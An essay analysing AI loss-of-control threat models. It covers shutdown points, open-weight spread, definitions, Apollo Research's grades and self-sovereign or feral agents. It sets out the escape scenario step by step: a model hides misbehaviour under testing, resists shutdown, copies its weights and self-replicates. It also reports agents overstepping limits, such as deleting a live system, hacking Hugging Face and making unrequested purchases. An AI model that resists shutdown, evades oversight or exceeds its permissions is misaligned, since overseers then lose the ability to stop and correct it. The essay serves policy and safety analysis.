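# Whether loss-of-control threat models fit the spread of widely deployed AI systems

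## How AI systems are deployed, copied and switched off

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In the standard accounts of how this could happen, an AI system breaks through a boundary that its developer set and reaches computers that the developer does not control, after which nobody can recall it. But many AI systems already run on a great many computers without having broken out, because people downloaded them or their employers bought them, and these systems can also be hard to remove. Whether accounts built around a single break-out describe them depends partly on where they run and who can stop them.

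### Weights, models and agents

Developers train an AI model by having computers process huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the strengths of the connections in a network of simple computing units. The resulting numbers, called weights, are stored in a file. For a leading model, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Copying the file requires no further training, and anyone who has it can run the model.

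The file that stores a model's weights does nothing until a computer loads it and uses the weights to turn an input into an output, which engineers call inference. Switching a model off can therefore mean either halting the computers that run it or destroying the file. After a halt, anyone who kept the file can start the model again by loading it on another machine. Containment, which means stopping a system from spreading or acting freely, can succeed while copies survive. Eradication requires removing every working copy, including dormant ones.

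A model by itself only produces output. An agent is a model together with the software, tools, memory and credentials (passwords and digital keys) that let it act over many steps. A program sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model might return a request to send an email. The program then sends the email from an account it can access, passes the result back to the model and requests the next step. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous technology, strongly emphasizes this division between program and model. The program is ordinary software, so ordinary measures such as closing the account or cutting the connection stop it, whatever the model outputs. But the program and the model usually run on computers belonging to different firms, which complicates stopping the agent.

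### Hosted and open-weight models

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers and everyone else uses the model over the internet. Some providers let customers build the model into their own software, or even adjust its behaviour, without giving them the weights. The provider can change the model for all users at once, or withdraw it.

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it after release. Bengio and colleagues point out that the sites that distribute models can take a file down, which will deter many casual users but does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. A fix to an open-weight model reaches only the users who choose to install it, whereas a fix to a hosted model reaches every user.

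The main distribution site is Hugging Face, which by its own account grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face (2026)). In August, Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen family of open-weight models, claims more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives, or altered versions built by other people. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its own site, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. Neither the number of derivatives nor the number of downloads measures how many copies are running. An automated process may download the same file fifty times, and one download may end up on a thousand machines.

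Agents have spread quickly as well, at least among big firms. In McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Most prominent agents depend on hosted models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, almost all of which relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The index leaves out small and home-built agents, which probably use open-weight models more often.

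### Who can switch off what

A point of control is a place where one party can stop or change a system. Perez lists six for a running agent: the model's output, the program's access to tools, the server the program runs on, the servers the model runs on, the chips underneath and the electricity supply. Stopping an agent at any one of them leaves something else going. Sorted by who holds the switch, and with network operators and governments added, the position is roughly this:

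| Who holds the switch | What it stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| User | The task that user started, if the product has a stop control | The agent's work for other users |
| Operator, the person or firm deploying the agent | The agent's program, accounts and access to tools | The model, for everyone else who calls on it |
| Cloud host, which rents out computers | The machines it rents to that operator | Copies on other hosts, including any the operator starts afterwards |
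| Model provider | A hosted model's answers, to one customer or to all | The agent's program and any instructions already issued; every downloaded copy of an open-weight model |
| Network operators and online services | Traffic and accounts they can identify as the agent's | Computation on the machines themselves |
| State | Whatever it can order the parties within its reach to stop | Machines abroad, and machines nobody has traced |

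None of these switches undoes what an agent has already done. Messages stay sent and altered records stay altered.

Some of the switches may also be missing. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. They found no documented stop option for four agents that act on their own, and some business platforms only allow stopping every agent at once. They read documentation but did not test the products, so undocumented stop options may exist. One of the four is Breeze, a tool from the software firm HubSpot that businesses use to build their own agents. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, so a runaway Breeze agent would involve at least three parties, none of which sees the whole system: the business that configured it, HubSpot and OpenAI.

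Perez also studied what happens when AI systems do harm, using a sample from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. Two language models coded each incident under a protocol fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained, they found no point at which the system was stopped. With deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, somebody usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and other systems that act autonomously, the technical means to intervene were mostly missing. The 80% figure probably overstates how often stopping fails, because a system that someone halts before it does damage is less likely to enter a database of harms.

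A state and a provider acting together can stop a hosted model very fast. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from two models named Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people. Perez classes the order as an export-control measure, and no law on shutting down AI systems was involved. The shutdown was reversible, and Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A similar order against an open-weight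 model could reach download sites and cloud hosts under US jurisdiction, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

### Threat models and three test cases

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps and under which conditions. Security engineers write threat models to decide where to put defences. For example, someone who expects burglars to come through the front door buys a better lock, which doesn't help if the burglar already has a key.

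The same holds for AI. If the feared event is an escape, in which an AI system comes to run on computers its developer or operator does not control, it makes sense to guard the weights, restrict the system's internet access and watch for attempts to get out. Perez read the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found provisions for delaying, withholding or confining a model, but none for halting one already running. The companies can halt a running model, as events in June showed, but they have not written down when they would. How well such defences cover systems that are already in many places depends on the kind of spread, and three hypothetical cases help to distinguish the possibilities.

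In Case A, copies of an open-weight agent run on rented or hijacked machines in many countries. The active copies that can add further members form a population. It has persistence if it continues after people remove some of its members. Nobody can switch off the whole population. The developer of the weights can do nothing about copies already made. A cloud host can shut down the machines it rents out, the owner of a hijacked computer can wipe it after noticing the agent, and a state can give orders on its own territory, but each of these removes only some of the copies.

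*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could become hard to switch off. An ordinary agent stops when its sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials. An agent that earns enough to pay its own bills no longer needs the sponsor, but it still stops if the host shuts down the one machine it runs on. Only an agent that can also set up working copies of itself elsewhere (self-replication) can survive the loss of any single machine. Even then, if all the copies draw on one shared wallet that the developer set up, the developer can hinder them by taking the money out.

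By February 2026, when Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote *Into the mist*, tens of thousands of agents had begun posting on Moltbook, a social network made for them. Clark wrote that once open-weight models are good enough to drive such agents, the ability to control them through proprietary platforms "drops to zero". That seems right about a model provider's ability to switch the agents off, but too strong about control in general. Clark adds that the agents would then multiply according to the computing power available, and the owners of that computing power could still restrict its use.

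In Case B, a group of hosted agents acts outside its permissions while the weights stay with the provider. A real example is the incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents under test reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The provider can stop the whole group by refusing to answer its requests, although instructions already issued may still be carried out. A program built to work with several companies' models could also switch to another provider, and 9 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined let their users choose among providers. Operators can shut down the programs, and the owners of the systems under attack can block them. Refusing requests is by far the most powerful of these measures, as long as the provider knows there is something to stop and can tell which requests come from the agents. If it can't tell, it has to cut off all its users.

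In Case C, thousands of organisations license the same AI system. Each can switch off its own copy, and no copy has escaped or resists being switched off. But no organisation is willing to act alone because of dependence, which means that switching a system off would harm its users more than they are willing to accept. A bank that gives up the system while its competitors keep it bears the full loss itself and removes only one copy out of thousands.

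Whether anyone other than the customers can switch off every copy of a system depends on where the weights are. If the provider hosts the system, it can shut it down everywhere, and so can a state with authority over the provider. If customers run the system on their own machines, the provider can cancel their licences, which legally obliges them to stop using it but does not shut it down. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring an organisation to stop using a system the Act classes as high-risk once it has grounds to think the system dangerous, and to tell both its supplier and the authorities. Perez notes that such duties apply only between adjacent parties in the supply chain, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

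The June shutdown gives a small indication of the disruption a general stop would cause. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026), a trade-press report, described companies scrambling for alternatives after 15 days without the model. But Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so the episode shows inconvenience more than the dependence that Case C assumes.

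## What loss of control means and what the standard scenarios assume

Whether any of these three cases counts as loss of control depends on whose definition one uses. Older industries have not settled on a meaning either. In aviation the phrase can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it covers both a runaway chain reaction and a lost radioactive source. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected these usages for *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and concluded that none of them carried over to AI.

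### The main definitions

The first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, used "loss of control" for cases where general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, keeps this idea but also has a more exact wording, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The difference matters for systems that people could remove only by causing severe disruption. If removing an AI system meant shutting down a country's data centres for a month, people could disagree about whether that was a clear path to regaining control, but it would certainly be extremely costly.

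The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It sets no condition about whether control can be recovered. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rest of the passage, which lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. Any of these may cause loss of control, but it can also occur without them.

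In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) describe loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) describe it as an AI system departing so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcomes.

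The word "operator" affects which cases count as loss of control. Suppose a firm's agent has locked the firm out of its own accounts, but the cloud host can still shut the agent down. The firm has lost control by the Institute's definition, but not by the *International AI Safety Report*'s, which requires the system to be outside *anyone's* control.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also separate losing control *of* AI from losing control *to* AI. People lose control of an AI system when it gets past its safety measures, copies itself or connects to outside systems without permission. They lose control to AI when they hand over decisions bit by bit, or find that they cannot resist something they do not understand. The paper's example is the Soviet Union, whose citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to a party, while the political system developed behaviour that nobody in it fully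 controlled. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think a gradual onset is the most likely one. Yet none of the seven warning signs they propose would appear if a bank slowly became unable to do without its software. Nearly all of the signs concern how a particular AI system behaves: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and drift in behaviour over time.

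The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* drew a similar contrast between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Barrett and colleagues report that others distinguish a decisive loss, meaning a quick and open takeover, from an accumulative one, in which small harms and weaknesses build up until some event triggers the loss. Researchers also disagree about how capable the AI has to be. Some mention loss of control only when discussing AI that far exceeds human intelligence, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

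One of the broadest definitions of loss of control is in a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It covers any one of several kinds of misconduct by an AI system, such as breaking its designers' rules, exceeding its intended scope or subverting a shutdown mechanism. One of the narrowest is in a 2024 action plan by the company Gladstone AI, which describes a future system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

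### Apollo Research's grades

Because they could not reconcile the definitions, Stix and colleagues turned to scenarios that researchers had written. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. They kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost.

They placed these 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence, as Apollo uses the term, is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from acting further and halting whatever it has already set in motion. It does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

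The result is three grades of loss of control. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, and the main example is human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded: two pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. The other four were Strict because they ended in extinction.

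Behind the graph is a simple formula. A scenario that costs *x* dollars gets the position

100 × log₁₀(*x*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so that an outcome costing one dollar sits at 0 and extinction, priced at $550 trillion, sits at 100. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, which puts it at 71. Stix and colleagues draw the line between Deviation and Bounded at $1.4 billion, or position 62. They took that figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation.

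They use the same dollar figure for both axes, reasoning that harm which takes longer to stop usually costs more, though they grant that the match is imperfect. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal. The graph can't show a system that is extremely hard to remove but has so far done little damage, as Case A might in its first year, or a disaster that somebody could easily have stopped.

In a footnote, the study excludes human disempowerment, the loss of people's power over their own affairs, because of its "uncertain nature". This is understandable for a method that needs a price for every outcome, but it means that the scarcity of slow, diffuse scenarios on the graph is not evidence that such scenarios fall outside loss of control. Bengio and colleagues make a similar division in the table of contents of the 2026 report, which lists loss of control under malfunctions and risks to human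 autonomy under systemic risks.

### Adversarial and accidental loss of control

Gruetzemacher builds a taxonomy on the 2026 wording but reaches a quite different conclusion. The taxonomy first separates scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. The second group includes both extinction and futures in which people survive but AI has permanently marginalized them.

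The extremely severe scenarios divide into two kinds. In adversarial loss of control, an advanced AI system intentionally seeks to undermine human control. Accidental loss of control results from how AI systems and institutions interact. Agents might respond to each other faster than people can supervise them, or compete for energy or financial liquidity until a vital supply runs out. People might also depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it, or be unable to agree to switch it off.

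That last possibility is almost exactly Case C. Apollo Research's study sets it aside, while Gruetzemacher treats it as an ordinary example of loss of control, although both start from the *International AI Safety Report*. They seem to read "outside of anyone's control" differently. Each bank in Case C controls its own copy of the system, so nothing has been lost if control means that somebody can switch a copy off, but quite a lot has been lost if it means that the banks could together choose to stop and carry out that choice.

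Gruetzemacher separates adversarial from accidental cases because they call for different emergency measures. An adversary adapts to whatever people try against it, while an accident ends once someone breaks the links that keep it going. Case A fits neither description well. The agents may be copying themselves only because a user told them to, with no intention of undermining anybody, yet the copies that are hardest to find will remain after each attempt at removal. To the people removing them, this could look a lot like an adversary. Gruetzemacher allows that some cases overlap, and Case A is probably one of them.

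### The escape scenario step by step

When most people hear of loss of control, they think of stories more specific than any of these definitions. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, is fairly typical, as are the variations that others have written on it. One variation is *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. In it, the leading company's AI system, Agent-4, discovers plans to shut it down in favour of a safer version and breaks out of containment in October 2027. Such stories run roughly as follows.

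1. A developer trains a model that ends up pursuing something other than what the developer intended.
2. The model works out that shutdown or retraining would get in the way. Nobody has to have trained it to want to survive. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues explain, staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal, including harmless ones.
3. It behaves well under testing and conceals what it is doing.
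4. It gets out, for example by copying its weights to computers that the developer does not control.
5. It obtains money and computing power and sets up more copies of itself, some of them perhaps dormant.
6. People notice and try to remove it. They fail, or they succeed only after a catastrophe.

This sequence rests on five premises, which do not have to occur together.

The standard scenarios assume an identifiable system. Agent-4 has a name, a developer and one set of weights, and everyone in the story knows what they are looking for. "The system" would be harder to identify in a population descended from several of the many thousands of modified versions of Qwen, each run by a different party for a different purpose.

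The standard scenarios assume that the system crosses a boundary, which means there must be a place where it belongs, usually its developer's computers. An open-weight model has no such place once its developer has published it, so copies on other people's machines have not escaped from anywhere.

Samuel Hammond, whom the essay *The Hugging Face Incident* cites, uses the term "rogue AI" only for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, not for one that merely misbehaves.

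The standard scenarios assume that people lose control at a single moment, the break-out. But in the Agent-4 timeline, weaker AI systems copy themselves freely across the cloud from the middle of 2026, more than a year before the break-out in the post's title, and at first they are too limited to matter much. So even in these scenarios, crossing a boundary and becoming dangerous can happen at different times. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" where nobody can say when it happened.

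The final premise is that control cannot be regained, though many published scenarios do not assume this. In one that Stix and colleagues grade as Bounded, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and operations at hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the affected systems offline. The AI resists removal, so recovery is slow, but it eventually succeeds.

The table shows how far the definitions share these premises. "Possible" means that the definition mentions the feature as one of several causes or forms of loss of control.

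| Definition | Identifiable system | Crosses a boundary | Works against control | Threshold moment | No way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | Yes | No | No | Implied by "come to operate" | No clear one |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 wording | Yes | No | No | No | Possible; extreme cost is enough |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Yes | No | Possible | No | No |
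| Somani and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Yes | Exceeds its authorised limits, wherever it runs | No | Implied | For the operator |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes | Possible | Possible | No | No |
| Hammond's "rogue AI" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gruetzemacher, adversarial | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, but extremely costly |
| Gruetzemacher, accidental | Not necessarily | No | No | No | No, but extremely costly |

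Some of these entries are debatable, but the pattern is fairly clear. Escape is a condition only in Hammond's notion of a rogue AI, which is not a definition of loss of control. Nearly all the definitions assume that one can identify the system in question. The criticism of focusing too much on escape therefore applies better to the stories, and to threat models that follow them, than to the official definitions.

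*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026), a study of how outsiders could detect loss of control, uses two threat models. In the first, an agent escapes from the place where it started and acquires resources by itself. In the second, an organisation legitimately deploys an agent, which then goes beyond what it was supposed to do. Their example of the second is an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues recommended putting more of the near-term effort into agents that organisations have deployed themselves, because that threat requires only abilities that AI systems already have. Several of the experts they interviewed also said that as an agent proves useful, its operators check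 its work less carefully and end up giving it authority they never meant to give.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

All of these definitions describe losing control without defining control itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that being in control means being able to set goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must be plausibly attainable but not certain to come about without any action. A goal here is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that somebody desires.

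This definition excludes outcomes that happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that nobody can reliably bring about without cheating, such as winning the lottery. It does not mention power over AI. People want control for the results it brings, and power over AI may not bring them. To use their example, a farmer with a splendid harvest who cannot cook will stay hungry.

Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals an entity, which can be a person, a company, a state or even a loose group such as a research community. They call whatever the entity uses to pursue its goals a system, so the term covers much more than computer systems. A delivery company's system includes its trucks and drivers, and each driver is also an entity with their own goals. An entity must meet four conditions to be in control.

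It must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. A group whose members cannot make any choices together does not meet this requirement.

Control requires a working control loop: repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding how to respond and intervening. A thermostat that cannot measure the temperature cannot regulate it, however powerful the boiler.

To control its results, a system needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which is enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. Ashby expressed this numerically. Suppose the environment can disturb a system in *D* ways and that, under any one response, each disturbance leads to a different result. A system with *R* responses then cannot reduce the number of different results below *D*/*R*. With a thousand kinds of disturbance and ten responses, at least a hundred different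 results remain possible, though the system's owner probably wants only one.

The goals of the parts must also be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole and with one another. The delivery company cannot keep its promises if its drivers pursue other goals.

People can therefore lose control without AI gaining any. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court, the court can no longer establish facts reliably, even though no AI system is running it. Control is also always relative to who has it and at what level, so a loss at a lower level does not have to cause a loss at a higher one. When a truck breaks down, its driver can no longer finish the route, but the company may send another truck and deliver every parcel on time.

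Some sociologists would object that this still overstates how much control is possible. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never control it, so "losing control" would mean losing something people only imagined they had. Chin and colleagues answer that people are in control in the sense that matters, however imperfectly, if they can observe how a system responds and then intervene in ways that reliably bring about what they want. The disagreement seems to be mostly about words, since both sides accept that people can steer a society by changing its conditions but can't command it like a machine.

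### The three cases under this account

In Case A, copies of an open-weight agent run on rented and hijacked machines in many countries. If the developer wants to recall the weights, it has been unable to do so since the day of release, so it lost control in this respect before any agent had done anything wrong. The owner of a hijacked laptop who notices the agent and wipes the disk has regained control over the laptop. A government that wants its territory free of the agents has poor sensing, because nobody has a list of the copies. All the affected machine owners together would have the means to do much more, but they are hardly an entity, since they have no way to set a common goal.

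Whether humanity has lost control in Case A depends much more on what the agents do than on whether they escaped. If they only waste electricity and send spam, people can still feed themselves, run hospitals and hold elections, so the loss of control stays at a low level. That level rises if the agents interfere with any of those activities.

Case B, the group of hosted agents acting outside its permissions, is mainly a failure of sensing, since the provider has to notice the agents before it can refuse their requests. It is also a failure of alignment, because the agents are pursuing something that neither the provider nor the operator wants. Once the provider has found them, it can regain control within minutes. The organisation they were attacking never controlled the agents, but it lost control of its own servers and may need weeks to regain it, even if the provider could have stopped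 the agents at any time.

In Case C, each bank's own control loop works. The bank could switch its copy off, but it would lose ground to its competitors. The failure is in alignment and goal-setting among the banks as a group. Each bank's aim of not falling behind conflicts with an aim that all of them might share, and they have no body through which to adopt the shared aim and hold one another to it. A regulator with authority over every bank could set and enforce that aim. Whether humanity, or one country, has lost control in Case C may therefore depend on whether such a regulator exists and would be willing to act.

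Under this definition, control requires only the ability to set attainable goals. A bank that can't manage without the system may stop wanting to, and it would then count as fully in control because it achieves everything it still aims for. Chin and colleagues treat losing the ability to set goals in one domain as a partial loss of control, which would cover the bank, but someone then has to say which goals a bank or a society ought to be able to set. The escape scenario avoids this problem because almost everyone agrees that people should be able to switch off Agent-4.

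### When ordinary failures count as loss of control

This concept is broad enough to include many everyday problems. Chin and colleagues' examples include an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy, and the chipmaker AMD finding that an AI coding tool was much less capable than the company had believed. They acknowledge that loss-of-control scenarios in their sense "have existed for a long time".

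Stix and colleagues consider this breadth dangerous. They object to a loose reading of the EU Code, under which any failure to "reliably direct" a model might count as loss of control. That reading would include the coding agent that wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest one. If officials hear that loss of control happens every week and that the damage is a lost database, they may not react when someone warns them of a case that threatens the power grid.

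One of their two arguments for excluding such incidents is legal. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. A single unwanted purchase meets neither condition. This is a good argument, but it doesn't limit loss of control to break-outs, because an AI system that thousands of banks rely on, as in Case C, could meet both conditions while staying where it was deployed.

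The other, weaker argument is that researchers evidently do not use the term for small events, because none of the 12 scenarios Stix and colleagues assessed fell below $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues chose works that reflect on the implications of future AI progress, and people who write such works seldom describe small failures such as a mispriced plane ticket. They also had to drop 28 of their original 40 scenarios because the outcomes were not concrete enough to estimate in dollars.

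The natural reply to the charge of excessive breadth is that control comes in degrees, so the Air Canada chatbot incident need not be classed simply as loss of control or not. The airline briefly lost a little control over its prices, but its higher-level goals were untouched and no other entity lost control of anything. Described this way, the incident is unlikely to alarm a minister. Apollo Research's three grades also separate cases by degree, as do the warning levels of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which run from 0, where nobody has observed any of the warning signs, to 5, where control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work.

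The reply only succeeds if the degrees measure the right thing, and these three scales measure different things. Apollo Research's graph measures damage, the lower warning levels depend on where and how often people have seen the signs, and Chin and colleagues' scale depends on whose goals are at stake and how important they are. Suppose that in Case A nobody can eradicate the agents any longer, but all they do is use a little stolen computing power. Judged by damage, this is a Deviation, even though a Deviation is supposed to be easy to contain and this is not. Judged by goals, it is a nuisance to a few thousand machine owners and almost no loss to humanity. Yet a government would surely want to know now whether it could get rid of the agents later, in case a new version turned out to be harmful. Apollo's persistence axis could show this if someone measured persistence separately from damage.

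## Descriptions of spreading AI systems as species, feral animals and self-sustaining agents

People who expect AI agents to spread beyond anyone's control have compared them to small businesses, invasive species, stray animals and chain letters. The comparison people choose affects how they would try to remove the agents. For example, someone who thinks of them as businesses would try to cut off their income, and someone who thinks of them as invasive species would try to find them early.

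### Agents that pay their own way

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. Operational independence means that it works without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means that it obtains and spends enough money or computing power to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means that it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means that it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

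An agent can have some of these properties without the others, so Qu and colleagues arrange them in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What ends its operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using accounts and computers that a sponsor provides | The sponsor stops the program or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Earn at least as much as it costs to run | The host shuts down its machine, however much money the agent has |
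| 3. Replication-persistent | Set up working copies on other machines | People remove copies faster than the agent adds them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own tactics, tools and code in response to countermeasures | Qu and colleagues name nothing |

A level 4 agent, the last entry, can still fail. It has to find computers to run on, and it disappears if copies are removed faster than it makes them. Adaptation makes both failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common such agents are, but not whether they exist. They add that even a few could matter, as early malware did.

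A self-sovereign agent does not have to be disobedient either. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that keep the goals their developer gave them. A level 4 agent might still be doing exactly what its developer asked, such as earning money indefinitely, long after the developer has lost interest.

In Case A, where copies of an open-weight agent run on rented and hijacked machines, the copies that pay their own rent match level 3 quite well. Copies on hijacked machines do not need to earn anything, so freezing the agents' money would stop only the copies that pay rent. The hosted agents in Case B are at level 1 because the provider can withdraw the computers they run on. The banks' system in Case C has thousands of paying sponsors and no resource autonomy. Yet if the banks run it on their own machines, no single party can easily shut it down, which is the effect Qu and colleagues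 expect from persistence. In this case the effect comes from the number of willing customers, so measures against copying or self-funding would not prevent it.

### A new species, sovereign or rogue

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, takes up this definition in an essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball compares the arrival of self-sovereign agents to introducing a new species into an ecosystem. The ecosystem is the entire digital world, and the species consists of swarms of cooperating agents, which might combine models from several companies and spread across dozens of cloud hosts.

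Ball calls this inevitable. Some of the abilities that self-sovereignty requires also make agents more useful to businesses, and others probably come with greater intelligence and longer tasks. As in the escape scenario, an agent with a long-term goal may also protect its money, computing power and copies. A company might train its own models not to behave this way, but it cannot make every other company do the same. Ball also reports meeting people, some well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents as performance art or because they believe computation can never be dangerous.

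The plan for deliberate release is probably the best of these reasons, since only one such person has to succeed. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the comparison suggests. It looks close to inevitable that somebody will release a self-sovereign agent, but less certain that a large population will follow. Most species that people carry to a new place die out there, and Ball grants that self-sovereign agents might be few if working for themselves isn't very profitable.

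Ball distinguishes sovereign agents from rogue ones. An agent is sovereign if its weights are not in any single place where a human could shut it down, and it acquires the resources it needs to keep running. It is rogue if it does harmful or forbidden things without human approval. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were rogue but not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers and they did not try to obtain other computers. An agent that supported itself by honest translation work would be sovereign but not rogue. Case B involves rogue agents. Case A involves sovereign agents, which are also rogue when they hijack machines. The system in Case C is neither, since it has owners and does what they want, and the problem there arises between the owners.

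Ball opposes banning all sovereign agents because some may be harmless. A ban would shut them out of legal work and push them towards crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. Ball would instead give every agent a permanent identifier, like a Social Security number. If an agent works for a person, others could use its identifier to trace it to that person. Authorities could also use the identifiers to freeze the assets of ownerless agents that commit crimes and exclude them from the legitimate economy. Ownerless agents might also face limits on buying houses or operating bulldozers. The proposal would still let people speak anonymously.

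The identifier could belong to the individual agent or to its whole model family. If it belongs to the family, serious crimes by some agents could get every self-sovereign agent built on that model blacklisted. Ball thinks this risk would give the AI systems that increasingly do research at AI companies a reason to align their successors well.

Such a scheme works by controlling access to markets and services, so it would put pressure on agents that rent computers and sell their work. But a copy can run on a hijacked laptop without that access. Ball also admits that nobody is close to building the infrastructure.

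### Feral agents and wildlife law

In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) ask what happens to an AI agent when its owner dies. The agents they describe hold cryptocurrency and operate through a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers maintain together so that no single operator can alter it. If the owner dies or loses the digital key, the agent goes on paying its bills from its wallet. Nobody watches or corrects it any more, and its behaviour drifts towards whatever keeps money coming in. Hu and Fangting call such an agent feral. When its money runs out, it freezes, but anyone can revive it decades later by topping up the wallet.

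Self-sustaining agents already exist in part. Since 2024 a project called Spore.fun has run agents that hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. Qu and colleagues consider most agents of this sort fragile, because they depend on a single source of income, typically meme coins, and a change in one platform's rules can ruin them.

An article from Human Progress defines "feral" by reproduction rather than ownership. Animals are domesticated if people control who mates with whom, and feral if they have escaped and regained their autonomy. If a criminal launched the copies in Case A and still collects their earnings but can no longer stop them from copying themselves, the copies are feral by this test but not in Hu and Fangting's sense, because they have an owner. Control over reproduction matters more to anyone trying to remove the copies, while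 a court looking for someone to pay damages cares about the owner.

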